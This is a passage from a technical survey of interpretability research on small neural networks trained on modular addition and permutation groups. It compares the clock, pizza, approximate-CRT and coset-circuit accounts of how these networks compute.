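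In the pizza, a small change to either embedding moves the midpoint by the same amount, so the gradients are equal. In the clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the gradients generally differ. Model A scored 99.4% and Model B 33.4%.

This is good evidence that Model A does not use the clock, but the result depends heavily on the model's design. Model A adds the contributions of the two embeddings before the hidden layer, so only a direct connection that carries the second embedding past the attention step can make the gradients differ. A score near 100% would therefore be likely whatever the model had learned to do with the sum.

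The second measure, distance irrelevance, is more informative about the method. It is based on the logit of the correct answer for every pair of inputs. The researchers grouped the pairs by the difference a−b, calculated the standard deviation of the logits within each group, and divided the average of these by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the difference completely determines the logit, since the logits within each group are then identical, and close to 1 if the difference has no influence.

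The pizza should score low on distance irrelevance, because its logits depend on how far apart the inputs are. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The researchers give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for the pizza and 0.4 to 1 for the clock. When distance irrelevance and gradient symmetry disagree, the researchers treat the first as decisive for identifying the pizza and use the second to rule out the clock.

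### Testing one circle at a time

In a more detailed test, the researchers reduced Model A's embeddings to two principal components, the directions along which a set of points varies most. This left a single circle. They then measured how much of the variance in all the logits (more than 205,000) each of the two formulas explained.

| Frequency of the remaining circle | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
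|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.2% | 75.4% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 75.6% |
| 44 | 99.3% | 75.4% |

The two formulas share the factor cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the pizza formula perfectly. The clock's 75% is therefore not partial support for the clock.

The errors also followed the predicted pattern. With one circle left, Model A answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With its first six principal components, which form the three main circles, it reached 91.4%. The 99.7% above is higher because that test removed only the accompanying circles from the embeddings. Model B reached 100% with six components, and with one circle left, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b.

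With a single circle, Model B's correct logits unexpectedly varied with the sum a+b, although the clock formula gives every correct answer the same logit. The researchers suspect that the final step is imprecise when only one circle remains, but they did not establish this.

In a later study, *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks with constant attention on the same task. They examined the logits of one complete network, without isolating a circle, and found that the better-fitting formula depended on which part of the logits they measured. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the full logits, and the pizza formula explained 86%. For the part that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

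The doubled frequencies explain the difference. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined, most neurons carried a small wave at twice their main frequency, which had the same effect as an accompanying pizza. Its contribution is positive where the pizza is weak and negative where the pizza is strong, so it evens out the logits. If the doubled wave has a weight of 0.42, for example, the combined factor stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, while the pizza's own factor ranges from 0 to 1. The network can then produce logits much like the clock's without using the clock's method.

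Model A's low distance irrelevance shows that its logits were evened out less. Weight decay may be the reason. Zhong's team set it to 2 and Yip's team to 0.01. If weight decay shrinks the accompanying circles, weaker decay should leave more of them in place. Neither team tested this explanation.

### Changing the strength of attention

Models A and B are the two ends of a range. To study what lies between them, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate, α. Each attention weight became a mixture of its ordinary value and the constant 1:

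new weight = α · ordinary weight + (1 − α) · 1

At α = 0 attention is constant, as in Model A, and at α = 1 it is ordinary, as in Model B. The researchers trained many one-layer networks with random attention rates. In one set of runs, every network had a width of 128 (the length of its embeddings), and in another the width varied from 32 to 512.

Networks with a low attention rate mostly learned the pizza, and those with a high rate mostly learned the clock. In wider networks, the change from pizza to clock came at a higher attention rate, and the boundary between the two regions was almost a straight line. The researchers explain that widening a network makes its hidden layer more capable but leaves each attention weight a single number, which gives the ReLU route an advantage over multiplication by attention.

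"The Clock and the Pizza" describes the change between the two designs as a sharp transition, borrowing the term "phase transition" from physics. But it also reports networks with intermediate scores, and suggests that some of a network's circles may work as clocks while others work as pizzas. The result held in networks with a smoother function in place of the ReLU, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, or with an equals sign added to the input, as in Nanda's network.

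A network's design makes one method more likely but does not fully determine which one it learns, and a network with full attention can still learn the pizza. Wider networks were more likely to do so, so the researchers trained networks of width 1,024 with full attention. After several attempts, they found one with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.16, well within the range for a pizza. In another network with full attention, a pattern like the pizza's appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

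The measures also have limits. The researchers tried networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. These networks usually had very high distance irrelevance, as a clock would, but their logits didn't quite follow the clock's pattern. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, which later argued that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm, repeated both measurements with every possible a, b and c. Neither measure always separated the networks with full attention from those with constant attention. This overlap alone doesn't show that there is a single algorithm, since Zhong's team had already found a pizza in a network with full attention.

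### Networks without circles

The clock and the pizza were the main algorithms only among networks with circular embeddings, and most of the networks failed the researchers' test for circularity. The test takes the first four principal components of the embeddings, finds the single wave that best matches each one, and averages the share of variation each wave explains. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if the average was at least 99.5%. Models A and B both scored about 99.8%.

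| Layers | Networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.3% |
| 2 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 11.6% |
| 4 | 6.1% |

The researchers excluded the other networks from their main comparison and left a detailed analysis of them for later work. Some of these networks had embeddings that formed a line when the numbers were put in a suitable order. Others formed looping three-dimensional curves similar to Lissajous figures, the patterns that appear when waves of different frequencies are plotted against each other. The threshold was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have only narrowly missed it. The comparison therefore shows how attention affects whether circular networks use the clock or the pizza algorithm, but not how common either algorithm is among all networks that learn the task.

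McCracken and colleagues later offered an explanation for the looping curves. In a network trained on addition modulo 91, they applied a Fourier transform to each principal component. Two components with the same frequency formed a circle when plotted against each other, and two with different frequencies formed a looping curve. The looping curves could therefore come from plotting a component of one circle against a component of another.

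This explains how such pictures can arise, but not why so many networks failed the test. The test scores each component separately, so a component that is a pure wave passes regardless of the other components' frequencies. The networks that failed must have had at least one component that was not close to a single wave. McCracken's team wrote that they had answered all the open questions about non-circular embeddings, but they demonstrated this on only one network.

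## Surveying many networks: two algorithms or one?

McCracken and colleagues explained the looping curves as part of a larger claim that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. Their argument covers single neurons, then groups of neurons that share a frequency, then how a whole network combines its frequencies. They tested the claim on thousands of networks, with and without attention.

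### Neurons that add two waves

Nanda and colleagues had described most neurons with a formula that included products of a wave in a and a wave in b. McCracken and colleagues found a simpler form by looking at each neuron's input sum, the weighted total it computes before applying the ReLU. In the first hidden layer, this total was close to

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

which is one wave in a plus one wave in b, at the same frequency. The shifts s and t vary from neuron to neuron, and a neuron responds most strongly when a equals s and b equals t. The researchers call this a simple neuron. Its output weights follow a third wave, cos(w(c − s − t)), so it contributes most to the logit of the answer s + t.

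The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Nanda's team fitted the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, and Nanda's approximation showed that applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves gives something close to a product. The main disagreement is about attention. In the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, attention multiplies the waves before the neurons receive them, so the neurons' input sums should contain products too.

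A simple neuron cannot compute the answer by itself. On a 12-hour face, for example, a neuron with shifts 2 and 3 has its maximum input sum, 2, for 2 + 3, and it raises the logit of 5 the most. For 3 + 4, its input sum is still 1.73, and it still raises the logit of 5 more than that of the correct answer, 7. A network needs many neurons at the same frequency with different shifts, so that their combined contributions peak at the right answer.

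### Approximate cosets

A wave whose frequency divides the modulus sorts the numbers into exact cosets. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6. With modulus 67 and the same frequency, it repeats every 6.09 numbers, and its values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are 1, 0.996, 0.98 and 0.96. These numbers do not form a coset, since 67 is prime, but the wave has nearly the same value at each of them.

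McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. To build one, they put the numbers in their order round the circle for the chosen frequency, pick a centre, and include some neighbours on each side. In the earlier example with modulus 7 and frequency 3 (0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2), the number 0 and its nearest neighbours form the approximate coset {2, 0, 5}. Exact cosets are the special case in which several numbers share one point on the circle.

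The researchers prove that simple neurons in the first layer give a positive output only on approximate cosets, and that later layers work with weighted sums of these. The theorem adds little on its own, because the definition of an approximate coset allows any number of neighbours, and the researchers acknowledge that every wave satisfies it. With modulus 67 and frequency 11, for example, the wave is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers. The case for approximate cosets therefore depends on measurements of whether real neurons are simple.

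### From exact remainders to approximate ones

The proposed common algorithm is named after the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders after division by those numbers together identify the answer. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. If an answer between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, there are thirteen candidates: 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because none of the other candidates does.

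The theorem turns one large addition into two small ones. For example, 60 and 41 can be added modulo 91 by adding them modulo 7 and modulo 13. Modulo 7 they become 4 and 6, which sum to 3. Modulo 13 they become 8 and 2, which sum to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that matches both results is 10, and 60 + 41 = 101 is 10 more than 91. A network could do the same with waves, because a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers and a wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13.

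McCracken and colleagues first expected networks with composite moduli to do exactly this. Early results supported the expectation, since the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But a network often learned only one such frequency, along with others that produced no exact cosets, and they found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron. They concluded that the networks follow a looser version of the theorem, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem (aCRT). Each of a few frequencies narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the network outputs the number that fits all the frequencies.

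Three of the key frequencies in Nanda's network show how this works with a prime modulus. The correct answer to 60 + 70 modulo 113 is 17, and each of the three scores a different set of candidates highest.

| Frequency | Highest score | Next two | Next two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 17 | 9, 25 | 1, 33 |
| 35 | 17 | 59, 88 | 46, 101 |
| 52 | 17 | 67, 80 | 4, 30 |

Only 17 appears in all three rows. The network adds up one wave per frequency rather than forming these sets explicitly, and a candidate's score falls gradually with its distance from 17 on each circle. The clock's logits come from the same sum of waves. The aCRT therefore describes how the network combines several frequencies, but not how it computes each wave.

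### Why a few frequencies are enough

A wrong answer can score nearly as high as the right one only if it lies close to it on every circle. If a wrong answer had, say, a one in three chance of being close on any given circle, its chance of being close on all of five circles would be 1 in 243. On average, fewer than one of 112 wrong answers would then be close on all five. Tripling the modulus requires only one more circle, so the number of frequencies needed grows logarithmically with the modulus.

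McCracken and colleagues worked this out for m randomly chosen frequencies of equal weight. By their estimate, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus and ln is the natural logarithm. For a lead of about 0.16m and a probability of one half, this simplifies to m > ln n. That gives 4.5 for a modulus of 91 and 4.7 for 113, and even a modulus of one million would need only about 14 frequencies.

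Nanda's network had five key frequencies, which fits well, but the researchers chose the lead and the probability themselves, and they note that other choices can change the result considerably. The derivation also replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, so the rate of growth is a better test than the exact number.

For that test, they trained networks without attention on moduli from 3 to 4,999, and transformers with constant or ordinary attention on moduli from 7 to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. In all three designs, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the curves for the two kinds of transformer were nearly identical.

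Networks with one hidden layer that receive the symbols directly, without an embedding, are an exception to the rule. They learn all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduced how many frequencies the networks learned. McCracken and colleagues could produce this reduction at will but could not explain it.

### Testing the formula across designs

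The researchers also tested whether their formulas could replace real neurons. They trained networks with one to four hidden layers, without attention and with each kind of attention, at ten learning rates and many strengths of weight decay. For each combination of these settings, they trained ten networks from different starting points and replaced the neurons with fitted formulas. A large share of the combinations passed the test, meaning that all ten networks still answered every question correctly.

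Sums of separate waves in a and b were enough for every layer of networks without attention, but only for the first layer of transformers. Later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b, which come from products of the separate waves. So something like the clock's angle addition appears in transformers, but after the first ReLU.

Some neurons in narrower networks had a small second frequency, which became rarer as the researchers widened the hidden layer from 512 to more than 16,000 neurons. In a separate set of 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, every design favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. This supports the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, though it also suggests exact and approximate cosets are not quite interchangeable in training.

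### A disc or a torus

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same group asked what shape the neurons' input sums form when all the neurons of one frequency are taken together. The answer depends on the shifts s and t. If they are equal for every neuron, a school identity gives

cos(w(a−s)) + cos(w(b−s)) = cos(ws)·(cos wa + cos wb) + sin(ws)·(sin wa + sin wb)

For each neuron, cos(ws) and sin(ws) are fixed numbers. Only the two quantities in brackets depend on the inputs, and they are twice the coordinates of the midpoint between a and b. All neurons with the same frequency therefore depend on the inputs only through this midpoint, as in the pizza algorithm, and the midpoints of all pairs fill a disc.

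If the two shifts vary independently, four quantities remain: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. They give the position of a on one circle and of b on another. All pairs of positions together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two circles' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc and loses information, because all pairs of opposite numbers, which are separate points on the torus, land on the center of the disc.

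The clock requires cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at this stage, and no weighted sum of the four quantities produces them. The theorem therefore rules out the clock, but only because it assumes simple neurons. Whether trained networks meet that assumption has to be measured.

The group first examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each network, they calculated the principal components of the input sums to the neurons of one frequency. In Model B, the original example of the clock algorithm, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc much like the one in Model A, the example of the pizza algorithm. A network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side needed four components, each explaining about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

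They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs, or 2,812 in all. The appendices give 703 as the number for each design, though the main text can be read as giving it for all four together. Two designs were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention and received the embeddings either added together or side by side. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the inputs to which it responded most strongly. If the neuron's two shifts are equal, these inputs are equal too.

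Neurons in the networks with added embeddings followed this pattern exactly, and those in both transformers mostly did, with some spread. In the side-by-side networks, the preferred inputs were widely scattered. The researchers compared the designs using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. This distance was 0.02 to 0.03 between the two transformers, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either transformer and the side-by-side networks. The small difference between the transformers was still statistically significant.

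For deeper networks, the researchers used a method that counts holes in a shape. A disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed hollow. Over 100 runs for each design and depth, the first layer usually formed a disc in the transformers and a torus in the side-by-side networks. Later layers moved towards a circle, where each position corresponds to an answer.

The group concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. Their evidence is strong for first-layer geometry, but the conclusion goes further than some of their other results support. They found a few first-layer neurons with product terms in transformers with ordinary attention, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe clock-like products in the later layers and logits of both kinds of transformer.

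The two transformers also remained far apart on gradient symmetry, one of the measures Zhong's team introduced, with a statistical distance of 0.78 between them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* labels this difference very strong in a table but calls it small in the accompanying text. For distance irrelevance, the statistical distance was 0.21. The designs can share a disc in the first layer and still differ in how their logits respond to the inputs.

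### High scores in a network without attention

*Grokking Can Be Steered*, a later study by Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), seems at first to provide new evidence for the clock algorithm. The researchers investigated whether the training method changes how many neurons a network uses. Equalising the size of the learning signal each neuron received raised the effective number of neurons from about 154 to 254 out of 256. To check whether the algorithm had stayed the same, they applied several tests to networks trained on addition modulo 31.

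In Sager and colleagues' main comparison, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run. By Zhong and colleagues' rule, this indicates a clock, and it is higher than Model B's 0.85. The clock and pizza formulas overlap, each explaining 0.81 of the variance in artificial logits generated by the other, so Sager and colleagues also tested whether adding the pizza formula improved a fit that already included the clock formula. Adding it raised the variance explained by 0.19 for artificial pizza logits, but by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks.

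These results are good evidence against the pizza algorithm, but they do not show that attention adds angles, because the networks had no attention. They had two hidden layers and received the two numbers side by side as bare symbols. Each first-layer neuron therefore summed one term that depended on a and another that depended on b, and this sum could not contain a product. Waves in a + b could appear only after a ReLU.

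A torus would explain the high scores. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the side-by-side networks also scored high on distance irrelevance, and the researchers concluded that the older measures mainly detect whether a neuron's two shifts differ. Sager and colleagues did not include the shifts in their tests of the algorithm, so the torus explanation is likely but not established.

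Their networks also contained much that neither formula describes. The clock-type waves explained 57% of the variance in the logits after standard training and 42% after the learning signals were equalised, but in both cases the fitted waves alone were enough to answer every held-out question correctly. The unexplained part varied considerably between starting points, so there is little sign of a second algorithm common to all runs.

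### What counts as the same algorithm

Most of these findings are compatible, because they describe the networks at different levels.

| Level of description | Constant attention | Ordinary attention | Side by side, no attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy | A few frequencies, scores added | A few frequencies, scores added | A few frequencies, scores added |
| Input to first-layer neurons | Disc | Mostly disc, some products | Torus |
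| Effect of a−b on the correct logit | Often strong | Varies widely | Weak |

Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary programs. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid used repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks use division, which does several subtractions in one step. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. The difference matters much more to someone who needs a fast program than to someone who needs the idea for a proof.

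Blass and colleagues also point out that a series of changes, each too small to create a new algorithm, can lead to one that looks quite different. The disc and the torus are connected in this way, because when the two shifts of each neuron differ very slightly, the shape is a torus but almost flat. A newer paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), therefore proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no answer.

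Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to networks. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other, and they argue that this definition works only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. They tested their comparison on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sorted the list and two counted its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks using different sorting methods were more alike (0.43 on average) than networks that sorted were to networks that counted (0.01).

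McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, whereas Nanda's team and Zhong's team used it for the calculation at a single frequency. McCracken's team compares the aCRT to a standard method of searching a graph, which stays the same whichever format the program uses to store its list of points. At this higher level, the clock and the pizza match. The match is somewhat informative, because the shared description would not fit a table of memorised answers or a network that needed half of all possible frequencies.

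Both networks are examples of the aCRT, but that label leaves out a lower-level difference that helps predict their mistakes. Opposite numbers are a particular source of error for a network that uses a disc, but not for one that uses a torus.

### The networks without circles

It is less clear whether the unified account covers the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside because their embeddings were not circular. The aCRT requires simple neurons, but the main components of the embedding don't have to form a circle. McCracken and colleagues' formulas worked in transformers with one to four layers, and most of Zhong's networks at each of those depths had failed the circularity test. If a similar share of the networks in the new survey failed it, many of the failing networks must have had simple neurons.

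That evidence is indirect because the survey grouped networks by design, depth and training settings, not by circularity. A direct check would be to fit each neuron in the networks that failed Zhong's test.

### Recurrent and diffusion networks

Waves also appear in quite different kinds of networks. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, studied a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. Trained on addition modulo 113, the network used six frequencies. The relevant parts of its final state matched waves in a + b with a relative error of less than 2%. Removing any one frequency left its accuracy at 99.4% or higher, but removing four reduced it to 28.3%, and removing all six reduced it to chance. One would expect this redundancy if several frequencies jointly narrow down the answer.

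In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum of two numbers, a and b. When each number always had the same image, the model used four main frequencies. Products of waves in a and b already dominated the input to its hidden layer, before that layer's non-linear step. Attention had therefore multiplied the waves, as in the clock that Zhong's team described, so the claim that this clock does not arise naturally does not hold for every kind of transformer.

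## Two readings of the same networks: matrices or cosets

Modular addition is the simplest case of a wider task, combining two elements of a group. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for every finite group, with addition by rotation as a special case, and reported that small networks use it. Within a year Stander and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same permutation tasks and concluded that they work differently. The two accounts disagree about what the neurons do, but most of the measurements fit both.

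### Composition with matrices

The first project began with a conversation at a party, where Sam Marks and Joe Benton saw a connection between representation theory and the composition of permutations. Marks contributed the core idea, and Nanda developed the complete version. The researchers called it group composition via representations, or GCR. It needs a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a, and it has three steps:

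1. Turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the two matrices. Because ρ is a representation, the result is ρ(ab), the matrix of the correct answer.
3. For each candidate c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix of c's inverse and take the trace. This gives the character of abc⁻¹, which serves as the logit for c.

The correct answer always gets the highest score, but other candidates tie with it if they have the same matrix, as happens in the sign representation. A representation with a different matrix for every element has no such ties, so it is enough on its own to solve the task. A network can also add the scores from several representations.

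As in modular addition, only the multiplication in the second step is hard for a network. The embeddings can store the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b), and the trace in the third step is a sum of the entries of ρ(ab), weighted by the entries of ρ(c⁻¹).

For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations, and their entries are the sines and cosines that Nanda's team had found in the embedding. Multiplying two such matrices gives the clock's identities for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). The trace in the third step is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock's logit. Fourier multiplication is therefore GCR applied to modular addition, with one irreducible representation for each key frequency. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the general algorithm, though the mathematics behind it is in standard textbooks.

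### The evidence on permutations of five objects

Their main network learned S5 from 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. The researchers first compared its logits with the characters of the six non-trivial irreducible representations. Only two correlated with the logits: the standard representation, at 0.77, and the sign representation, at 0.51. Characters of different representations are uncorrelated, so the squares of these correlations can be added, and the two characters together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

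The embeddings were just as sparse. Each embedding table had 120 rows and could contain up to 120 independent patterns, but it contained only 17, as expected from the 16 entries of the 4 × 4 standard matrices plus the single entry of the sign representation. The neurons fell into matching groups, with 119 for the standard representation and seven for the sign. The other two never became active.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the calculation. Blind guessing among 120 answers gives a loss of about 4.79.

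| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Remove the product's standard matrix from the neuron outputs | 7.55 |
| Remove the product's sign from the neuron outputs | 0.0009 |
| Replace the neurons with exact entries of the product's matrices | 0.0000007 |
| Keep only what lies outside the 17 directions in the output weights | 4.80 |

These results show that the network depends on the information in the two representations. They say less about the second step, the matrix multiplication itself, which the researchers worked out in full only for the sign representation. There the matrices are single numbers, s and t, each either 1 or −1. Two neurons together produce the absolute value |s+t|, as in the pizza, and two more produce |s−t|. The difference is

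|s+t| − |s−t| = 2st

so four neurons are enough to multiply two signs exactly.

A product of 4 × 4 matrices has 16 entries, each a sum of four multiplications. Chughtai's team expected the network to handle these similarly but did not trace how it did so. In the standard neurons, the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for 77% of the variance, and the entries of ρ(ab) accounted for only 11%. The team suspected that the remaining 12% was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU.

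They could also recover the product's standard matrices from the neuron outputs, with a mean squared error below 0.00000001. This shows that the outputs contained the information in those matrices, but not that the network got it by multiplying matrices. Before comparing, they had discarded everything in the outputs except combinations of the product's matrix entries, so a change of coordinates was bound to recover the matrices if all 16 independent combinations were present.

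### Which representations the networks learned

To test universality, the researchers trained networks of two designs on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. For every group, a few key representations explained on average more than 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights.

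The representations the networks learned changed from run to run. In 50 runs on S5, the networks most often learned the sign and standard representations. Some added others, and none learned the 6 × 6 one. The researchers had expected the networks to mostly learn representations with small matrices, but 5 × 5 representations were common. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than the other 4 × 4 one, even though the other performs better for the same total size of weights. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

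Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong form. They pointed out that studying only their main network would have revealed just two of the six possible circuits. They still hoped that researchers could assemble a "periodic table" of features for real tasks, of which each network learns a subset.

How well the characters fit the logits also varied. For addition, they explained 93% to 98% of the variance in networks without attention. For S5, they explained 84.8% in the main network but only 39%, 59% and 60% in the other three networks of that design. The researchers attributed the shortfall to the ReLU's imprecise multiplication and did not think it indicated a different algorithm.

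### Neurons with only a few values

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of 720 permutations of six objects. Starting from the earlier findings, they confirmed that the weights concentrated on particular representations, but they changed their explanation after looking at single neurons before the ReLU.

In these networks, a neuron's input is the sum of one number that depends on the left permutation and another that depends on the right. The researchers plotted the left number for all 120 permutations and found that it took only a few distinct values. In one neuron, it was nearly constant within each coset of a 20-element subgroup.

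S5 has 156 subgroups, few enough to check them all. For each neuron and subgroup, the team added up the variance within the cosets and divided it by the neuron's total variance. A score of zero means the neuron is constant on each coset. More than 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1 for at least one subgroup, and the great majority of those scored below 0.000001. The pattern developed during training. One neuron's score fell from 2.96 after 100,000 steps to less than 0.00001 after 130,000.

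Chughtai's team had nearly made the same observation. A two-dimensional plot of their embeddings showed clusters that matched the cosets of a subgroup with 12 elements. But the subgroup changed between runs, and the plotting method involves some randomness, so they were unsure whether the clusters meant anything.

### The sign neuron

The simplest coset neurons deal with even and odd permutations. For example, a neuron might receive 1 for an even left permutation and −1 for an odd one, and the reverse for the right permutation. If the left is even and the right is odd, the inputs sum to 2 and the neuron fires. If the left is odd and the right is even, they sum to −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. If both are even or both are odd, the inputs cancel.

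When the neuron fires, the product must be odd. When it doesn't fire, three cases are possible, two with an even product and one with an odd product. A second neuron with all its signs reversed covers the odd case that the first one misses.

The two teams agree about these neurons, because multiplying two 1 × 1 matrices is the same calculation as working out which half of the group contains the product. The even permutations are special, however, because knowing whether each input is even or odd tells you whether the product is even or odd. The only other subgroups of S5 that work like this are the two trivial ones (the identity alone and the whole group), so the rest of the circuit has to combine two different subgroups.

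### A neuron that tests one place

Stander and colleagues explain this with an example neuron. It uses the permutations that leave object 1 in place for its left input, and those that leave object 5 in place for its right input. With both, it can test whether the product has object 5 in first place.

In their convention, the right permutation acts first and the left one then rearranges the result. If the left permutation starts with 2, it moves whatever is in place 2 to the front. The product therefore starts with 5 exactly when the first number of the left permutation matches the place of 5 in the right one. The neuron's values for the two inputs are opposites:

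| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value, by the first number | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value, by the place of object 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the left permutation is 2 4 1 5 3. It starts with 2, so its value is 2. If the right permutation is 1 5 4 2 3, object 5 is in place 2, so its value is −2. The values sum to zero, so the neuron outputs zero. The product is 5 2 1 3 4, which starts with 5.

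With the same left permutation, changing the right one to 3 1 4 5 2 puts object 5 in place 4. The right value is then 2, so the sum is 4 and the neuron fires. The product is 1 5 3 2 4, which does not start with 5.

The ReLU again loses half of the information, because it sets negative sums to zero. With 5 1 4 2 3 on the right, the sum is 2 − 4 = −2, so the neuron outputs zero even though the product, 1 2 5 3 4, does not start with 5. Of the 25 combinations of left and right values, five cancel, ten give a positive sum and ten a negative one. The neuron therefore outputs zero in 15 cases, but the product starts with 5 in only five of them. Adding a neuron with the opposite signs solves the problem, since one of the two then fires unless the values cancel.

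### Twenty-five tests

Each pairing of one of the five objects with one of the five places has a test like this, for 25 in total. When the neurons for a test fire, the object is certainly not in that place, so the output weights can lower the logits of every permutation that puts it there.

For the product 5 2 1 3 4, five tests are inactive: 5 in first place, 2 in second, 1 in third, 3 in fourth and 4 in fifth. The other 20 are active, but none of them lowers the correct answer's logit. The candidate 5 2 1 4 3 swaps the last two objects, so two of the active tests lower its logit. Because every wrong permutation has at least two objects in the wrong place, the correct answer gets the highest logit without any matrices.

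Stander and colleagues call this a coset circuit and report that the output weights use the neurons almost exactly this way. The real networks were less uniform than the example. All had at least two sign neurons and a few neurons for the subgroups that fix one object, but many also used other subgroups, sometimes with only one or two neurons each. The cosets here are exact, unlike the approximate ones McCracken and colleagues proposed for modular addition.

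Neurons without a clear coset pattern contributed little. In 126 of the 128 networks trained on S5, accuracy did not change when the researchers removed every neuron with a score of 1 or more on their measure. In the other two, it fell to 99% and 98%. With a much stricter limit of 0.00001, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons and still had 100% accuracy.

### Breaking the circuit on purpose

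The team then changed the networks in ways that should have predictable effects if the coset explanation is right. The table gives averages over the 128 networks trained on S5.

| Change to the network | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the signs of both embeddings | 100% | 0.000002 |
| Reverse the left signs only | 0% | 22.39 |
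| Reverse the right signs only | 0% | 22.36 |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | Less than a trillionth |
| Add random noise with an average of 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add random noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add random noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

The left and right embeddings sort permutations into different kinds of coset, so swapping them reduces accuracy to chance. Reversing the signs of both embeddings doesn't hurt accuracy because values that cancelled before still cancel, but reversing the signs of only one stops them from cancelling. The noise results also fit the coset reading, since noise that raises the sums activates inactive neurons, while the ReLU removes much of the noise that lowers them.

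The absolute value has the most striking effect: it makes each neuron a complete test that outputs zero only when its two values cancel, and the loss falls far below that of the original network. Stander and colleagues considered this a very strange result that GCR does not predict.

Some of these tests separate the two explanations less well than others. Reversing the signs of two matrices leaves their product unchanged, and reversing one makes the product negative, so under GCR we would also expect the same three results for the signs. Even the absolute value test is not decisive. Chughtai's team had multiplied the signs using absolute values, and a network that multiplied larger matrices in a similar way might improve too. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), which gives a third account of these networks, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later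 got similar results from the same tests on a network that could not have been using the coset method.

### Why both readings fitted the outputs

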